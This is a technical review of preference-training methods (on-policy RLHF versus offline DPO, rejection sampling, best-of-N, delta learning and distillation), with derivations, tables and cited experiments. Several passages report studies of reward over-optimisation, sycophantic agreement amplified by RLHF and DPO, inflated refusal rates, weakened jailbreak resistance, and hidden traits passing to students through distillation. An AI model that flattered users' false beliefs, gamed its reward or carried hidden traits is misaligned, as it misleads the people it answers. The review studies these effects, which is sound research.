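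A method can appear better only because it has moved the model further, so the team plotted quality against KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed, strong policy, judged by the large preference model. At a given KL divergence, the on-policy models generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and chatbot answers. Tuning doesn't explain the advantage, because the team tried several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths for the offline models but only one configuration for the on-policy models.

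Offline training improved what its loss measures, which is how well a policy classifies response pairs. The policy's pick is the response that has gained more probability relative to the reference model. The offline policies picked the preferred response in 60–70% of the fixed pairs, while the on-policy ones stayed slightly below 50%, but the on-policy policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, classification accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

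The difference seems to arise because the updates change different probabilities. Likelihood displacement lowered the probability of the fixed pairs' chosen responses in every type of run, most sharply in the offline ones. On-policy training, however, acts on text that the policy is already likely to write, so each update directly affects its output. As a result, a developer who tested these models on the original labels would conclude that offline training had followed the annotators more closely, while one who read the models' answers would conclude that on-policy training had.

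On-policy training also did better on two of three datasets when the team replaced IPO with SFT on the better response of each pair. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. These models are small by current standards. The preferences also came from a single preference model, which is more consistent than a group of human annotators, so its choices were probably easier to learn.

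### What could explain the gap

Swamy and colleagues found the same advantage with DPO. They trained Pythia models to write summaries and started the reward model from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, adding only one output layer. For on-policy training, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the top and bottom ones as the new preference pair. They kept the loss and the other settings the same.

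GPT-4o preferred the on-policy models' summaries, and the difference in win rate stayed at roughly 10–12 points as the team trained on smaller fractions of the dataset. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap. A round of on-policy training improved a model already trained with offline DPO, both in GPT-4o's judgement and on an objective that combined fit to the data with closeness to the reference model. Exploiting GPT-4o's preferences therefore cannot fully explain the advantage of on-policy training.

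The best and worst of 25 samples probably differ more than the two responses in a typical human-labelled pair, so the design changes more than the source of the text. But Tang and colleagues saw an advantage without selecting extremes, and widening the contrast between fixed responses did not by itself help their offline models.

Fresh samples might be useful in themselves, which is roughly what Tang and colleagues conclude. Swamy and colleagues object that one could in principle compute the best policy from the reward model without sampling from the policy. To test whether redundant samples still make a good policy easier to find, they added prompts from the SFT dataset and nearly tripled the on-policy training data, but the win rate barely improved.

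Another possibility is that reward models benefit more than policies from varied data. The team built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose between them. On-policy training still improved the model already trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO. Both methods were then learning from the SFT model's own summaries, which suggests that part of the usual gap between them arises because other models or people wrote the fixed responses.

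Unfamiliar text cannot be the root of the difference between reward models and DPO policies, although reward models might cope with it better. Swamy and colleagues found that their reward model was better than a DPO policy at picking good summaries from new samples, but it was also better at predicting held-out choices from the original dataset, where the text was familiar.

### A simple judge and a difficult writer

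Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a *generation–verification gap*, meaning that it is easier to check an answer than to produce one. A fairly simple rule might be enough to judge a summary, such as whether it covers the main event and leaves out the details, but writing the summary means choosing each word in view of everything that could follow it.

If so, a reward model can learn the simple rule from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches all the policies the network can represent, including many that fit the pairs in more complicated ways. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, an offline method restricted to the smaller set would find the same policy as RLHF. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction except by fitting a reward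 model and optimising against it.

Some evidence supports the premise. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one was not visibly better. Judging these summaries therefore seems to need little capacity.

The theory also predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. With two-word summaries, on-policy training improved the offline model's win rate by about one point at most. In the other task, they labelled and scored summaries with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. To predict that score, a reward model would have to know the human summary for each prompt, and a policy with the same knowledge could write it out. On-policy training did not improve the score. Another pass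 of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

The two-word result is weaker evidence than it seems. Far fewer two-word summaries are possible than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset can cover them better, and a theory based on coverage would also predict a small gap. The ROUGE-L result is stronger evidence, but a reward model that fails to learn the scoring rule would supply poor labels under almost any theory.

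Nobody appears to have tested the explanation on contested questions. It is presumably easy to recognise that an answer favours immigration, so a reward model might learn a rule about stance from a few pairs and apply it to answers unlike any in the data. On-policy training would then spread a stance more widely than DPO would.

### How much coverage explains

The main rival explanation is coverage. Fixed pairs leave the policy uncontrolled on the responses they omit, as they did with answer C. Kim and colleagues argue that repeated rounds of sampling help because they move both the data and the reference model towards better responses. Xu and colleagues report that DPO improved on a real safety dataset when they reduced the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data.

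Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes but doubt that it explains everything. Adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on the model's own samples, does not completely close the gap. SimPO performs well on several benchmarks without a reference model. On-policy training also does better on some tasks where staying near the reference model has little value.

Tang and colleagues tested coverage more directly. They saved every pair that an on-policy run had generated, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy offline on them. Training on these pairs in the order they were generated reproduces the on-policy run exactly. The shuffled pairs cover the same prompts and responses, but on most of the datasets they brought little improvement over the original fixed pairs. The exception was probably chatbot answers. Shuffling did harm only when it was heavy, which suggests that a response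 is most useful when the policy is currently likely to write it.

Coverage mattered more under other conditions. When policies were trained with SFT on the better response instead of IPO, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as on-policy training. On two of three tasks, the shuffled pairs also closed more of the gap for larger policies. The shuffling test is therefore evidence that coverage doesn't fully explain the gap for small models trained with IPO, but it is weaker evidence about the much larger models that developers now train.

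### When fixed responses work better

On-policy data can also do worse than fixed data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds, using either fixed responses from UltraFeedback or the model's own responses in each round. The preference model PairRM labelled both kinds. The table gives the change in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in percentage points, from a single round:

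| Earlier preference training | Responses used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in this experiment | Fixed | +3.1 | +12.7 | +0.2 |
| None in this experiment | Own | +9.5 | +5.6 | −1.6 |
| One round on fixed responses | Fixed | +0.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| One round on fixed responses | Own | +12.8 | +12.5 | −1.1 |
| One round on own responses | Fixed | +2.3 | +8.5 | +1.5 |
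| One round on own responses | Own | +10.5 | +5.5 | +1.3 |

Llama always gained more from its own responses than from fixed ones. Zephyr gained more from fixed responses at first, but after a round of training on them, its own responses were four times as effective. Phi-2 mostly got worse when trained on its own responses. The on-policy runs had an advantage that the loop described above lacks, because PairRM served as the annotator and provided new judgements on every sample. They still did worse than training on fixed responses in several cases.

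Sun and colleagues propose that a weak model first needs varied responses, to learn what good answers look like, and later needs high-quality ones. They tested this by training Zephyr on a third dataset, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. At the start of training, this dataset raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own responses did. After a round on UltraFeedback, it added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback data and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Quality and variety therefore explain much of the pattern, although Zephyr's own responses still helped more in the later round.

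To choose between the sources, the team has the preference model compare the policy's responses with the fixed ones and uses whichever set wins more often. This test predicted most of the results but failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. The test selected Zephyr's own responses again, but the fixed ones worked better.

The effect of on-policy data also depends on the task. In the same paper, Pythia-6.9B did slightly better with fixed responses on general instructions, whereas Swamy and colleagues found a clear on-policy advantage for Pythia models writing summaries. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), which uses DPO throughout and varies the source of the data, supports the hypothesis that on-policy data helps mostly on tasks with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, and makes little difference on open-ended ones. Questions about abortion or immigration are closer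 to open-ended tasks.

### How sampling can amplify a flaw

A reward model only approximates what annotators want. If training optimises its scores too far, they keep rising while the answers get worse. This is called *reward over-optimisation*. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The preference model also became less accurate on the policy's samples as they became less like the pairs it was trained on. Win rates in the offline runs rose and fell in a similar way, so avoiding sampling does not prevent over-optimisation.

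Length is a simple example. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) attributes the wordiness of models trained with on-policy data to a reward model that favoured longer responses when selecting the pairs. Sun and colleagues' figures fit this account. After two rounds of training on its own responses, Llama's answers were 29% longer than at the start, while two rounds on fixed responses made them 10% shorter.

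The same process can affect how a model treats a user's beliefs. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse prompts in which the user states something false. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user with probability $p$, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its agreeing and correcting responses. Their result implies that the best RLHF policy agrees with probability

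$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

so agreement increases exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

A slight bias in the labels can have a large effect. If annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, its score is higher by 0.2. Training would then raise a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 65% at $\beta = 0.1$, or to 93% at $\beta = 0.05$. A rate of 0.1% would rise to only 0.7% at $\beta = 0.1$, because training would have so few agreeing responses to reinforce.

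Under ideal conditions, DPO has the same optimum as on-policy training, so the formula alone does not make on-policy training more dangerous. The methods can differ when the reward model makes an error on responses that no annotator compared. Suppose all correcting responses score 1, and agreeing responses score 0 except for an unusually charming 1% that the reward model wrongly scores at 3. On average, the reward model clearly favours correction. At $\beta = 1$, training cuts agreement from 20% to 10%. At $\beta = 0.25$, the exponential gives the charming responses so much weight that agreement rises to 88%. DPO does not use a separate reward model, so if those responses never appear in the fixed pairs, the error may have no effect.

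Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. They added such beliefs to factual questions and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger number of samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. The study did not train an offline model on the same pairs, so it cannot show whether DPO would have produced a smaller increase.

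### The missing comparison for values

These comparisons mostly measure quality. Few published experiments use the same preference pairs, vary only whether the model trains on fixed responses or its own samples, and then measure sycophancy, refusal or stance. The harmlessness results from Tang and colleagues come close, but one cannot tell from a win rate whether a model refused more often or just more politely.

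Studies of stance and refusal usually change something besides the source of the responses. Bhatia and colleagues measured stances under PPO and DPO on the same pairs, but with different losses and learning rates. Razin and colleagues found that refusals fell when models trained on pairs of their own responses but not when they trained on separate, human-labelled pairs, so the labels changed along with the source. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing refusals generated by the model over human-written ones, which also changes the dataset.

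For sycophancy, the best comparison on identical data covers only offline methods. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked models factual questions, challenged their correct answers, and counted how often they switched to a wrong one. OLMo-3-7B switched 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that use the rejected responses, including KTO, ORPO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO.

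Training on fixed pairs can still amplify a flaw. The chosen responses in this dataset agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%), yet sycophancy more than doubled without any sampling from the policy. OLMo's developers followed DPO with reinforcement learning on the model's own samples, and sycophancy stayed about the same. That stage rewarded verifiably correct answers instead of preferred ones, so it does not show how on-policy training with the original pairs would have affected sycophancy.

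## Keeping only the best responses: rejection sampling

Rejection sampling uses the reward model only to select responses, which the model then learns to imitate through SFT. No update directly lowers the probability of a bad response, and a response that wins narrowly counts as much as one that wins by a wide margin. Both features can change the positions the model takes.

### How developers use it

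Developers can keep only the highest-scoring responses to each prompt, as in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026), or every response above a quality threshold, as in the version *RIFT* (2026) describes. If, for example, all the model's answers to a question about abortion score badly, the first method still trains the model on the least bad ones, while the second drops the question from training.

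Recent recipes often select responses by testing whether they are correct instead of scoring them with a learned reward model. For the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers used QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, to generate up to 16 solutions to each of a set of programming problems, and kept those that passed automatically written tests. They also removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values, thereby selecting on values directly, without preference labels.

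Rejection sampling can also carry the results of reinforcement learning into a fresh model. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a vision-language model for physical-world agents, uses it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The first stage's model generated four answers per question, and the original pretrained model was then retrained on verified answers. The second stage started from this retrained model.

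The simplest method related to rejection sampling is SFT on the dataset's chosen responses. If the current model had written both responses in every pair, this would amount to training on the better of two samples. But other models or people usually wrote them, so SFT also pulls the model towards those writers' style and level of ability.

### The best-of-N distribution

Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ samples is called *best-of-N*. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the distribution it produces. For a given response $y$, let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. All $N$ samples score no higher than $y$ with probability $F(y)^N$, and all score strictly lower with probability $F^-(y)^N$.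 If no two different responses have the same score, $y$ wins exactly when the first event happens and the second does not:

$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Only the order of the scores matters. Multiplying them all by ten leaves this distribution unchanged, but in RLHF it has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

The drift from the reference model is easiest to calculate when there are so many possible responses that each one is very unlikely. Let $u$ be the share of responses that score below a given one. For a single sample, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $N$, it has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so the KL divergence is

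$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

because the last integral equals $-1/N$. This gives 0.64 for $N = 4$ and 1.84 for $N = 16$.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. A response with substantial probability covers a range of values of $u$, and merging those values into one outcome can only reduce the divergence. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as $N$ increases.

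SFT on the selected responses reproduces this distribution only approximately. If it did so exactly and the scores stayed the same, a second round of best-of-4 would be equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model.

### Rank and strength

Consider a model that supports a policy in 70% of its answers and opposes it in 30%, with a reward model that scores opposing answers higher. Best-of-4 returns a supporting answer only if all four samples support the policy, which happens with probability $0.7^4 = 0.24$. The other 76% of the time, it returns an opposing answer. The exponential reweighting that RLHF aims at gives a share that depends on the score gap $\Delta$:

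$$\frac{0.3\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{0.3\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 0.7}$$

The table below compares the two methods at $\beta = 1$. Its second column gives the share of annotators who would prefer the opposing answer under the Bradley–Terry model.

| Score gap | Annotators preferring the opposing answer | Opposing answers, best-of-4 | Opposing answers, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 76% | 34% |
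| 1 | 73% | 76% | 54% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% | 76% |
| 3 | 95% | 76% | 90% |

Best-of-4 uses only the ranking of the two answers, while reweighting also uses the strength of the preference. A developer could make the methods agree on a single question by adjusting $\beta$, but no single value works across a whole dataset. Reweighting moves the model more on questions where the preference is stronger. Best-of-4 moves it equally on every question where the model's answers split 70–30, even if annotators were almost evenly divided.

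The contrast is smaller when answers also differ in quality. Suppose each answer's score is a random quality, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 for opposing the policy. The bonus then decides the winner only when the leading answers are nearly tied, and best-of-4 raises the opposing share from 30% to only about 32%. A small bias in a reward model therefore has the most effect when the sampled answers are otherwise similar in quality.

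Best-of-N also limits how far one round can promote a rare answer, because no response can become more than $N$ times as likely as it was. If 1% of answers oppose the policy, best-of-4 can raise their share to just under 4%, however high their reward. Reweighting at $\beta = 1$ with a reward gap of 5 would raise it to 60%. Further rounds raise the limit, but they can remove variety. The equivalent of best-of-16 reduces the probability of a supporting answer from 70% in the 70–30 split to 0.3%.

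Ignoring the strength of a preference doesn't necessarily make the answers worse on average. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-N matched or beat reinforcement learning on win rate at the same KL divergence.

### Early experiments on scored text

A few months before DPO appeared, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with several ways of learning from the text that filtering discards. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of text. Automatic scorers rated the text for toxicity, personal information or, in the case of Python code, violations of a style guide. The ratings were therefore stand-ins for human preferences. For each task, the team used the same scored text with different objectives:

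- *Filtering* dropped documents that scored below a threshold and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training equal.
- *Conditional training* kept everything but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line. The finished model then generated text after a "good" marker.
- *Unlikelihood training* imitated the good passages and lowered the probability of the words in bad ones.
- *Reward-weighted regression* multiplied each passage's SFT loss by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its score. A fifth objective, advantage-weighted regression, first subtracted an estimate of the expected score.

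Filtering uses only whether a document scores above or below the threshold. Reward-weighted regression uses the size of the score. Its ideal solution has the same exponential form as RLHF's, with the training text in place of the reference model.

Conditional training gave the best overall trade-off. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011. Filtering was always first or second at removing unwanted content, but on two of the three tasks it reduced general ability the most, measured by how far the model's output diverged from that of a much stronger model. Reward-weighted regression reduced unwanted content only slightly and still reduced general ability, despite its theoretical resemblance to RLHF. Conditional training, and to a lesser extent filtering, made the models' vocabulary somewhat less varied, though no objective caused a collapse.

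The ranking also depended on the task. Unlikelihood training produced the model most resistant to adversarial prompts designed to elicit toxic text, but the least resistant to those designed to elicit personal information. This suggests that marking bad passages can have quite different effects from penalising the same passages, though the models were very small.

Korbak and colleagues mention one early successor, Google's PaLM 2, whose developers got good results on toxicity by adding such markers to only a fraction of the pretraining data. More recently, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) made use of coding agents' failed attempts, which often contain many correct steps. A critic model judged each step, and the agent was trained to imitate only the good ones, with the mistakes left visible as context. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software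 problems, discarding failed attempts improved the success rate by 2.4%, compared with 3.7% when their good steps were kept.

*RIFT* also trains on the rejected samples, weighting each response by its reward. A naive version of this loss has no minimum, because if a bad response has a negative weight, the loss keeps falling as that response's probability approaches zero.

### What imitation leaves out

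A chosen response shares many features with the rejected one. SFT reinforces all the features of the chosen response, whereas DPO responds mainly to the differences between the two. The rejected response therefore provides information about which features led to the preference, but SFT doesn't use it.

That can be an advantage when the difference is harmful. Sycophancy is one example. Blank and colleagues found that it rose less than half as much under SFT on the chosen responses as under DPO. The SFT run used five times the learning rate of the DPO run, so gentler training settings do not obviously explain its smaller effect.

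Refusals show the two kinds of learning separately. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) is a small study of safety training in Hausa. After SFT, evaluators rated 32% or 45% of the responses to harmful prompts as medium or high in quality, depending on the training data. Adding DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to 11%, and the models still refused every harmful one. But evaluators now rated 94–95% of their refusals as low in quality. DPO had improved the models' decisions about when to refuse, but its relative loss did not penalize them for writing less fluent Hausa.

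*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares training methods on three models that answer questions about images. In one test condition, SFT and ORPO, whose loss contains an SFT term, raised refusal rates to between 84% and 95%. With DPO, the rates were 31%, 40% and 89% for the three models, while SimPO changed refusal rates only modestly. Imitation thus gave more uniform results across models, as one would expect if it replaces a model's existing behaviour while DPO adjusts it. However, after SFT, about 31% of one model's responses mixed an answer with a refusal.

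These studies compare training a model to imitate given responses with training it on a contrastive loss. There seems to be no published experiment that fits a reward model to a set of pairs, trains one model by rejection sampling and another by DPO or reinforcement learning, and compares the two models' stances.

### Delta learning

Imitating the chosen responses can make a model worse even when DPO on the same pairs makes it better. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Even the chosen responses now came from models weaker than the ones they trained. The average scores on eight benchmarks were:

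| Model | Before training | SFT on the chosen responses | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

DPO's gains are small, but its results differ greatly from SFT's. Geng and colleagues call the difference in quality between the two responses the *delta*, and propose that a model can learn from it even when both responses are worse than its own.

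One experiment isolated the effect by counting sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 per response. SFT on responses with three sections reduced this to 4.4. DPO that preferred three sections to two raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. DPO that preferred two sections to three lowered it to 1.1, while pairs with three sections in both responses left the model's usual number almost unchanged. SFT did not match its training data exactly either, since training on nine-section responses produced 24.6 sections.

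A short calculation shows why the two methods can move in opposite directions. Suppose one source, with distribution $\pi_c$, writes every chosen response, and another, with distribution $\pi_r$, writes every rejected one. The scores that best explain the labels are then $\log(\pi_c/\pi_r)$, and putting them into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

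Suppose the model that opposes a policy 30% of the time is trained on preference data in which 20% of the chosen responses and 10% of the rejected ones oppose it. SFT on the chosen responses would lower the model's opposition to 20%. DPO on the same data at $\beta = 1$ would raise it to 49%, because opposition is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* appears to contradict this, concluding that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve. Its argument covers the case where the reference model writes the rejected responses. In that case, at $\beta = 1$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_r$ cancel, and the best policy is $\pi_c$, which is also SFT's target. Delta learning avoids this limit because its rejected responses come from a model weaker than the reference model.

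Geng and colleagues also tried the idea at full scale. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model with an average score of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, and built about 265,000 pairs by treating Qwen 2.5 3B's response as better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. DPO on these pairs raised the average to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as judge, raised it to 63.0. Even pairs whose chosen responses came from the 1.5B model, which itself averaged only 45.8, raised the score to 59.3.

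Increasing the delta helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale. Training Tülu on responses from Qwen's 72B model paired with responses from its 32B or 14B model made Tülu worse, and both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement does more harm when even the rejected responses are better than the model's own.

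The Olmo 3 developers adopted the method after more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made their model worse. They paired that reasoning with reasoning from the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B and trained on the pairs with DPO. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition rose from 66.2 to 70.7, but its score for following precise instructions fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

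The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) applied DPO to the same kind of data, Olmo 3's reasoning pairs, and accuracy at first fell. Instella is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Two mechanisms for balancing the sub-networks' workload had changed the top choice of sub-network for 54% of tokens. Switching both off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved the responses without harming reasoning. The pairs and the DPO loss itself stayed the same, although one of the mechanisms adds its own term to the training loss.

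### What else the contrast teaches

Two models differ in more than quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that when the same two models write every pair, any difference in their habits predicts the label. If the chosen model uses a feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model with probability $p_r$, a classifier that looks only at that feature picks the chosen response with accuracy

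$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model used bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points alone would identify the chosen response 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models would not remove the bias.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and an AI judge. They also trained it on versions with responses from a single pair of models. The original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by a mean of 0.1 points. Taking responses from more models without using a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they trained. This limits Geng and colleagues' result but doesn't overturn it, because the two teams trained different models and took responses from different pairs.

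The unintended lessons can also concern safety. DPO on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs left Tülu's refusal of plainly unsafe requests unchanged at about 96%, but its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. Geng and colleagues suggest that the delta between the paired responses favored weaker resistance, because the 3B model, which supplied the chosen responses, is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. This explanation fits their Llama pairs poorly, because the chosen model there was the more resistant one, yet Tülu's resistance still fell to 82.0%. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the prompts common to all these datasets may be partly responsible.

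Blank and colleagues have clearer evidence for their sycophancy result because they reversed the labels. About half of the preference data for OLMo 3's non-reasoning model consists of delta-learning pairs, in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Training on those pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the whole dataset. When the team marked the smaller model's responses as chosen instead, the rate of sycophantic agreement was 0.6%, down from 12.5% before DPO.

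## Distillation and traits the data does not mention

In distillation, a student learns from a teacher's outputs instead of the annotators' preference pairs. The student can pick up traits that its training text never mentions, and whether it does depends heavily on the training settings. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on 25,800 number sequences written by a model instructed to love cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they updated all of its parameters, and 87% of the time when they allowed only a very restricted kind of update.

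### Learning from text or from probabilities

The simplest form of distillation is SFT on the teacher's answers. Let $T$ be the teacher's distribution over responses and $S$ the student's. The average loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\big[\log S(y \mid x)\big] = H(T) + D_{\text{KL}}(T \,\|\, S)$$

where $H(T)$ is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. The student cannot change $H(T)$, so imitating the text amounts to minimising the KL divergence. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, use this identity to analyse what a distilled dataset contains.

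A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities can train the student to match them at every position in the teacher's text. The target is the same on average as when training on sampled text alone, but the signal is much less noisy. Suppose preference training raised the teacher's probability of opening an immigration answer with "Yes" from 68% to 70%. It would take about 2,100 sampled answers for that shift to equal two standard errors, while the teacher's probabilities show it on the first prompt.

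In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned a numerical task wrote continuations of three-word lists, and the researchers filtered out digits and words related to the task. A student trained to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on this text acquired some of the numerical skill. A student trained with the same settings on the sampled words alone did worse than a rule that always guesses the average.

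In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies the probabilities at each position, so the student learns from situations that its own writing creates. Hidden traits also pass to the student this way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that after training on about 5,000 student samples, every student gave its teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than a matched control student did. The students also got worse at predicting ordinary text, but the trait did not cause this, because the controls got worse too.

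### Covering the teacher's behaviours or settling on one

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The *forward* direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(T \| S)$, averages over the teacher's responses. It becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so the student tends to spread over all the teacher's behaviours. The *reverse* direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(S \| T)$, averages over the student's responses. It penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not, but it can stay small when the student leaves out one of the teacher's behaviours.

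Both divergences are zero when the student copies the teacher exactly, so the direction matters only when the copy is imperfect. Suppose a teacher argues for immigration in 60% of its answers, argues against it in 39%, and muddles the two arguments in 1%. A small student cannot keep the arguments apart, so it can either learn both and muddle them 30% of the time or learn only one.

| | For | Against | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
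|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Student that learns both arguments | 42% | 28% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Student that learns one argument | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.13 | 0.44 |

Forward KL favours a student that learns both arguments, while reverse KL favours one that learns a single argument. With the same teacher, the student's support for immigration would fall to 42% in one case and rise to 98% in the other.

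Imitating the teacher's text always uses the forward KL. On-policy distillation can use either direction, because a developer can compute the KL between the student's and teacher's next-token distributions in either order at each position of the student's text. Only the reverse order, summed over the whole response, gives the reverse KL in the table.

RLHF also minimises the reverse KL, since its objective equals a constant minus $\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. If a teacher had reached $\pi^*$ exactly, on-policy distillation with the reverse KL would solve the same optimisation problem as RLHF on the student, while SFT on the teacher's answers would minimise the forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi)$. A student too small to match the teacher could therefore take different stances under the two procedures, even though both rely on the same preference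 pairs.

### The teacher's answers as chosen responses

Developers can also distil through DPO by marking the teacher's answer as chosen and the student's own answer as rejected. As in delta learning, the label records only which model wrote the response.

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested whether the student's own mistakes are the best rejected responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, first with SFT and then with DPO. In the DPO stage they changed only the source of the rejected programs, all of which failed at least one test. Rejected programs from smaller models produced better students at every student size. For the 14-billion-parameter student, the success rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% as the share of rejected programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model went from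 zero to 100%.

A student that has already imitated the teacher tends to write programs that are almost correct. If the task is to return the largest number in a list, its program might fail only when every number is negative. That program is nearly identical to the correct one, so the pair gives DPO little contrast. A program that returns the smallest number would give it more. But DPO learns from more than the specific mistake. Rejected programs still worked better than gibberish of the same length after the team assigned them to the wrong prompts and shuffled their tokens.

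The chosen response matters too. Bilibili's developers trained a small chat model, Index-1.9B, to refuse unsafe requests and compared two kinds of chosen response, each paired with the SFT model's ordinary answer as the rejected one. One was a refusal written by a person. The other was a refusal the SFT model wrote when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the user's message) told it to refuse. According to the *Index SLM Technical Report*, the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget earlier abilities, while the self-generated ones taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects. The report gives no refusal rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

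Its explanation is that the SFT model gave the human wording a very low probability. The mathematics of next-token prediction supports this. Raising a token's log-probability pushes up its score in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is its current probability. The push is 0.1 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for one with a probability of 0.01. Unfamiliar wording therefore produces larger updates, which can also change the model's responses to other prompts.

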